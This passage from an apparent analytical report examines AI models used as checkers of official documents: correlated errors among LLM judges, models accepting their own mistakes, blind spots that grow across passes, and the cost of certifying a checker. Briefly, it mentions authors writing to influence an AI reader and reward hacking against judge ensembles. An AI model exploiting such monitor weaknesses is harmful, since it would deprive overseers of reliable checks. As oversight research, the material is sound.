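Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

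Using models from different companies hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors were only disagreements with the majority. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Other studies measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question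 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the 90.5% that the best single model got right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

There is some evidence that newer models differ more in the errors they make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked AI agents' work. The average overlap was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. This overlap is low, but it doesn't prove that the models err independently. If overlap means the share of two checkers' combined errors that both made, independent checkers that were each wrong on 20% of items would have an overlap of only 11%.

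The choice of second checker also matters. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 flagged about six paragraphs per scientific paper that no other model flagged, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged fewer than one.

None of these studies measured correlations for missed numerical errors in official documents, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

### People and models together

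A model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for those of people and a model. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to trust the group or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0%.

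The researchers could not find a way to reliably get that benefit. Even their best rules for choosing between the human and AI answers did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the share that people answered correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they worked with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when people worked with a different kind of help from it. The comparison was observational, so the AI help may not explain the whole drop, but the result fits the evidence on automation bias.

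Human reviewers share textbooks and training, so their errors are correlated too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) answers this objection by arguing that the important overlap is between the reviewer's errors and the author's. If a model wrote the document, a human reviewer is less likely than another model to share the author's blind spots.

Giving a second checker different evidence may help more than changing the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an AI judge adds most when it reads evidence that the first model did not use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes 41 sessions in which every AI critic approved work that users then rejected. The critics lacked the information needed to catch those errors, such as what the user had meant. In the Estonian gambling case, the different evidence for a second checker could have been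 the state budget.

### Models that check their own text

A public body that uses the same model to draft a document and to check it is probably using the weakest form of AI checking. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by a model of another family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. In the study of medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer.

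A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open-weight models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so these models often had the knowledge but didn't use it.

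Pasting a draft into a new conversation and asking the model to check it as someone else's work may not catch many errors. In Tsui's tests, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had actually made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as another person's. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest. A different model, a calculation in code or a source record would probably help more than a new conversation.

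### How a blind spot can grow

Authors correct the errors a checker flags, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it cannot detect. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 errors and the checker can detect 80 of them. It finds three-quarters of those on each pass, and repeated passes can catch different errors, as o3's runs did on SPOT. The other 20 are errors it cannot detect on any pass, like the imaginary sale on credit.

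| | Errors left | Invisible to the checker | Found on the next pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 |
| After one pass | 40 | 20 (50%) | 15 |
| After two passes | 25 | 20 (80%) | About 4 |

Two passes remove 75 errors, or 75% of the total, but the number of new flags falls by about 94%, from 60 to about 4. A regulator who judged quality by counting flags would therefore overestimate how much the documents had improved.

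In this example, the share of errors that the checker can't detect grows, but their number does not. The number could grow if people stopped looking for these errors, or if authors and drafting software adapted to what the checker accepts. Authors can also write documents in ways that influence an AI reader.

According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and adding AI judges that share blind spots can make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several judges removes their individual quirks but not an error that all of them endorse. When Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds of self-checking, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers on every dataset ended up wrong and accepted, and the models corrected less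 than 6%.

The growing blind spot has been argued for but not yet measured in official documents. The closest real case is the study of journals that adopted statcheck, but it counted only the errors that statcheck can detect.

### Certifying a checker

Before anyone can rely on a checker to leave only correct numbers unflagged, someone has to measure how many errors it misses. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling unflagged pages. If a checker finds all of 300 known errors, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a checker that missed 1% of errors would find all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If it misses one, reaching the same conclusion requires a test with about 470 known errors.

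Planting 300 errors is feasible, since it would take 600 hours at FIND's rate of two hours each. The result would apply only to similar errors in similar documents, and only to the model version tested. Even the same model's error rates can change within months, as Claude Opus 4.7's did, so a certificate could soon be out of date.

Using natural errors would take much more work. If 5% of filings contain an error, a sample needs about 6,000 filings to include 300 faulty ones. At four hours each, checking them by hand would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person, who would also miss some errors. *Pramana* (2026) describes this as a regress, because measuring an AI judge requires correct answers, and getting better answers requires a better judge, which somebody then has to measure. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than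 the model it evaluates can't cut the number of correct answers needed by more than half.

Comparing two checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting how many fish appear in both, and the same method works for errors if the checkers are independent. Suppose there are 100 errors and each checker finds 64. Independent checkers would have about 41 in common, and the formula 64 × 64 / 41 gives about 100. If the checkers' results had a correlation of 0.5, they would have about 52 in common, and the formula would give 78. Together they would have found about 76, so only two or three errors would seem to remain when there were about 24.

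### "The Verification Tax"

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that better models are harder to audit. It studies calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a checker is 90% sure of each verdict in a group but only 80% of them are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap across all levels of confidence. Calibration error doesn't measure the share of errors a checker misses, so the results apply only indirectly to document auditing.

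The main theorem concerns how precisely anyone can estimate the calibration error from m items with known answers. In the worst case, the uncertainty is roughly proportional to (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes eight times as many items. With L = 1 and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 items and 2.3 for 8,000, ignoring a constant factor. If auditors can choose which confidence levels to test, the cube root becomes a square root, and halving the uncertainty takes only four times as many items.

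Under this formula, the uncertainty falls as a model makes fewer errors, so an auditor who accepts a fixed margin, such as two percentage points, needs fewer items for a better model. Better models are harder to audit only if the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate. In that case, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises the number of items needed by a factor of 100.

Wang also proves that an auditor with fewer than about 1/ε items, where ε is the error rate, can't detect a calibration error as large as ε. The same idea applies to documents. A checker that misses 1% of errors will often catch all 100 errors in a test, in which case the test can't distinguish it from a perfect checker.

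Wang claims that no method can reliably estimate a model's calibration without known answers, even with another AI model as judge. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds in which a model receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but is well calibrated in only one. The judge has no information that distinguishes them. This is a serious problem for questions whose answers lie outside the document, such as whether a sale happened. It is much less serious for checking a sum, because the same rows can't have different totals in two worlds, and code can calculate the total.

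The paper's experiments are weaker than its mathematics. Wang tested whether a model's confidence is related to the size of its calibration gap. The abstract reports no significant relationship in 80% of 27 combinations of model and benchmark, while the results section reports 89% of 14. Neither percentage is possible with that number of combinations, by the same reasoning as the GRIM test. For example, 12 of 14 is 86% and 13 of 14 is 93%. Wang may have calculated the relationship for only some of the combinations. The theorems don't depend on these figures.

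### The case for AI oversight

Many documents will get no thorough check unless an AI does it. No person will compare the millions of pairs of numbers in a long auditor's report. GPT-5 read FIND's documents in minutes and found natural errors in them. A person still makes the final decision. The errors that remain may be harder for the checker to see, but there are fewer of them. Readers already depend on auditors, peer reviewers and parliamentary lawyers whose miss rates nobody has certified.

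Direct evidence comes from a study of court papers. A court can issue a default judgment against a defendant who does not respond, if the claimant's papers meet certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers with an AI assistant judged whether papers met these requirements faster and more accurately than reviewers without one, and rejected fewer valid cases. The assistant did not seem to make reviewers miss more defects, but this is uncertain because the sample contained few defective cases.

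### The case against it

A supervisor must be able to vouch for documents that passed the check as well as those that failed it. Confirming flags is easy but gives no information about the errors that nobody flagged. Adding models helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. People who could catch the remaining errors may catch fewer of them once they see the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues, in their study of confirmation bias, cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

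Some of the most harmful errors are the hardest for a checker to detect. The arithmetic is still correct when a sale is invented or a tax bill covers the wrong games. As checkers remove the simple mistakes, officials will see fewer flags and may conclude that they need fewer reviewers. AI will also draft more of the documents, so the author and the checker will increasingly miss the same errors. A public body could then publish fewer errors overall but leave the serious ones uncorrected for longer.

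Both arguments depend on what reviewers do with the time that AI saves. If they use it to examine source records and doubtful judgments, they can find errors that the AI checker can't. If their employers cut their jobs instead, nobody may look for those errors. A trial could give AI checkers to some offices and not to others, then use full independent audits to count every kind of error left in both groups' published documents.
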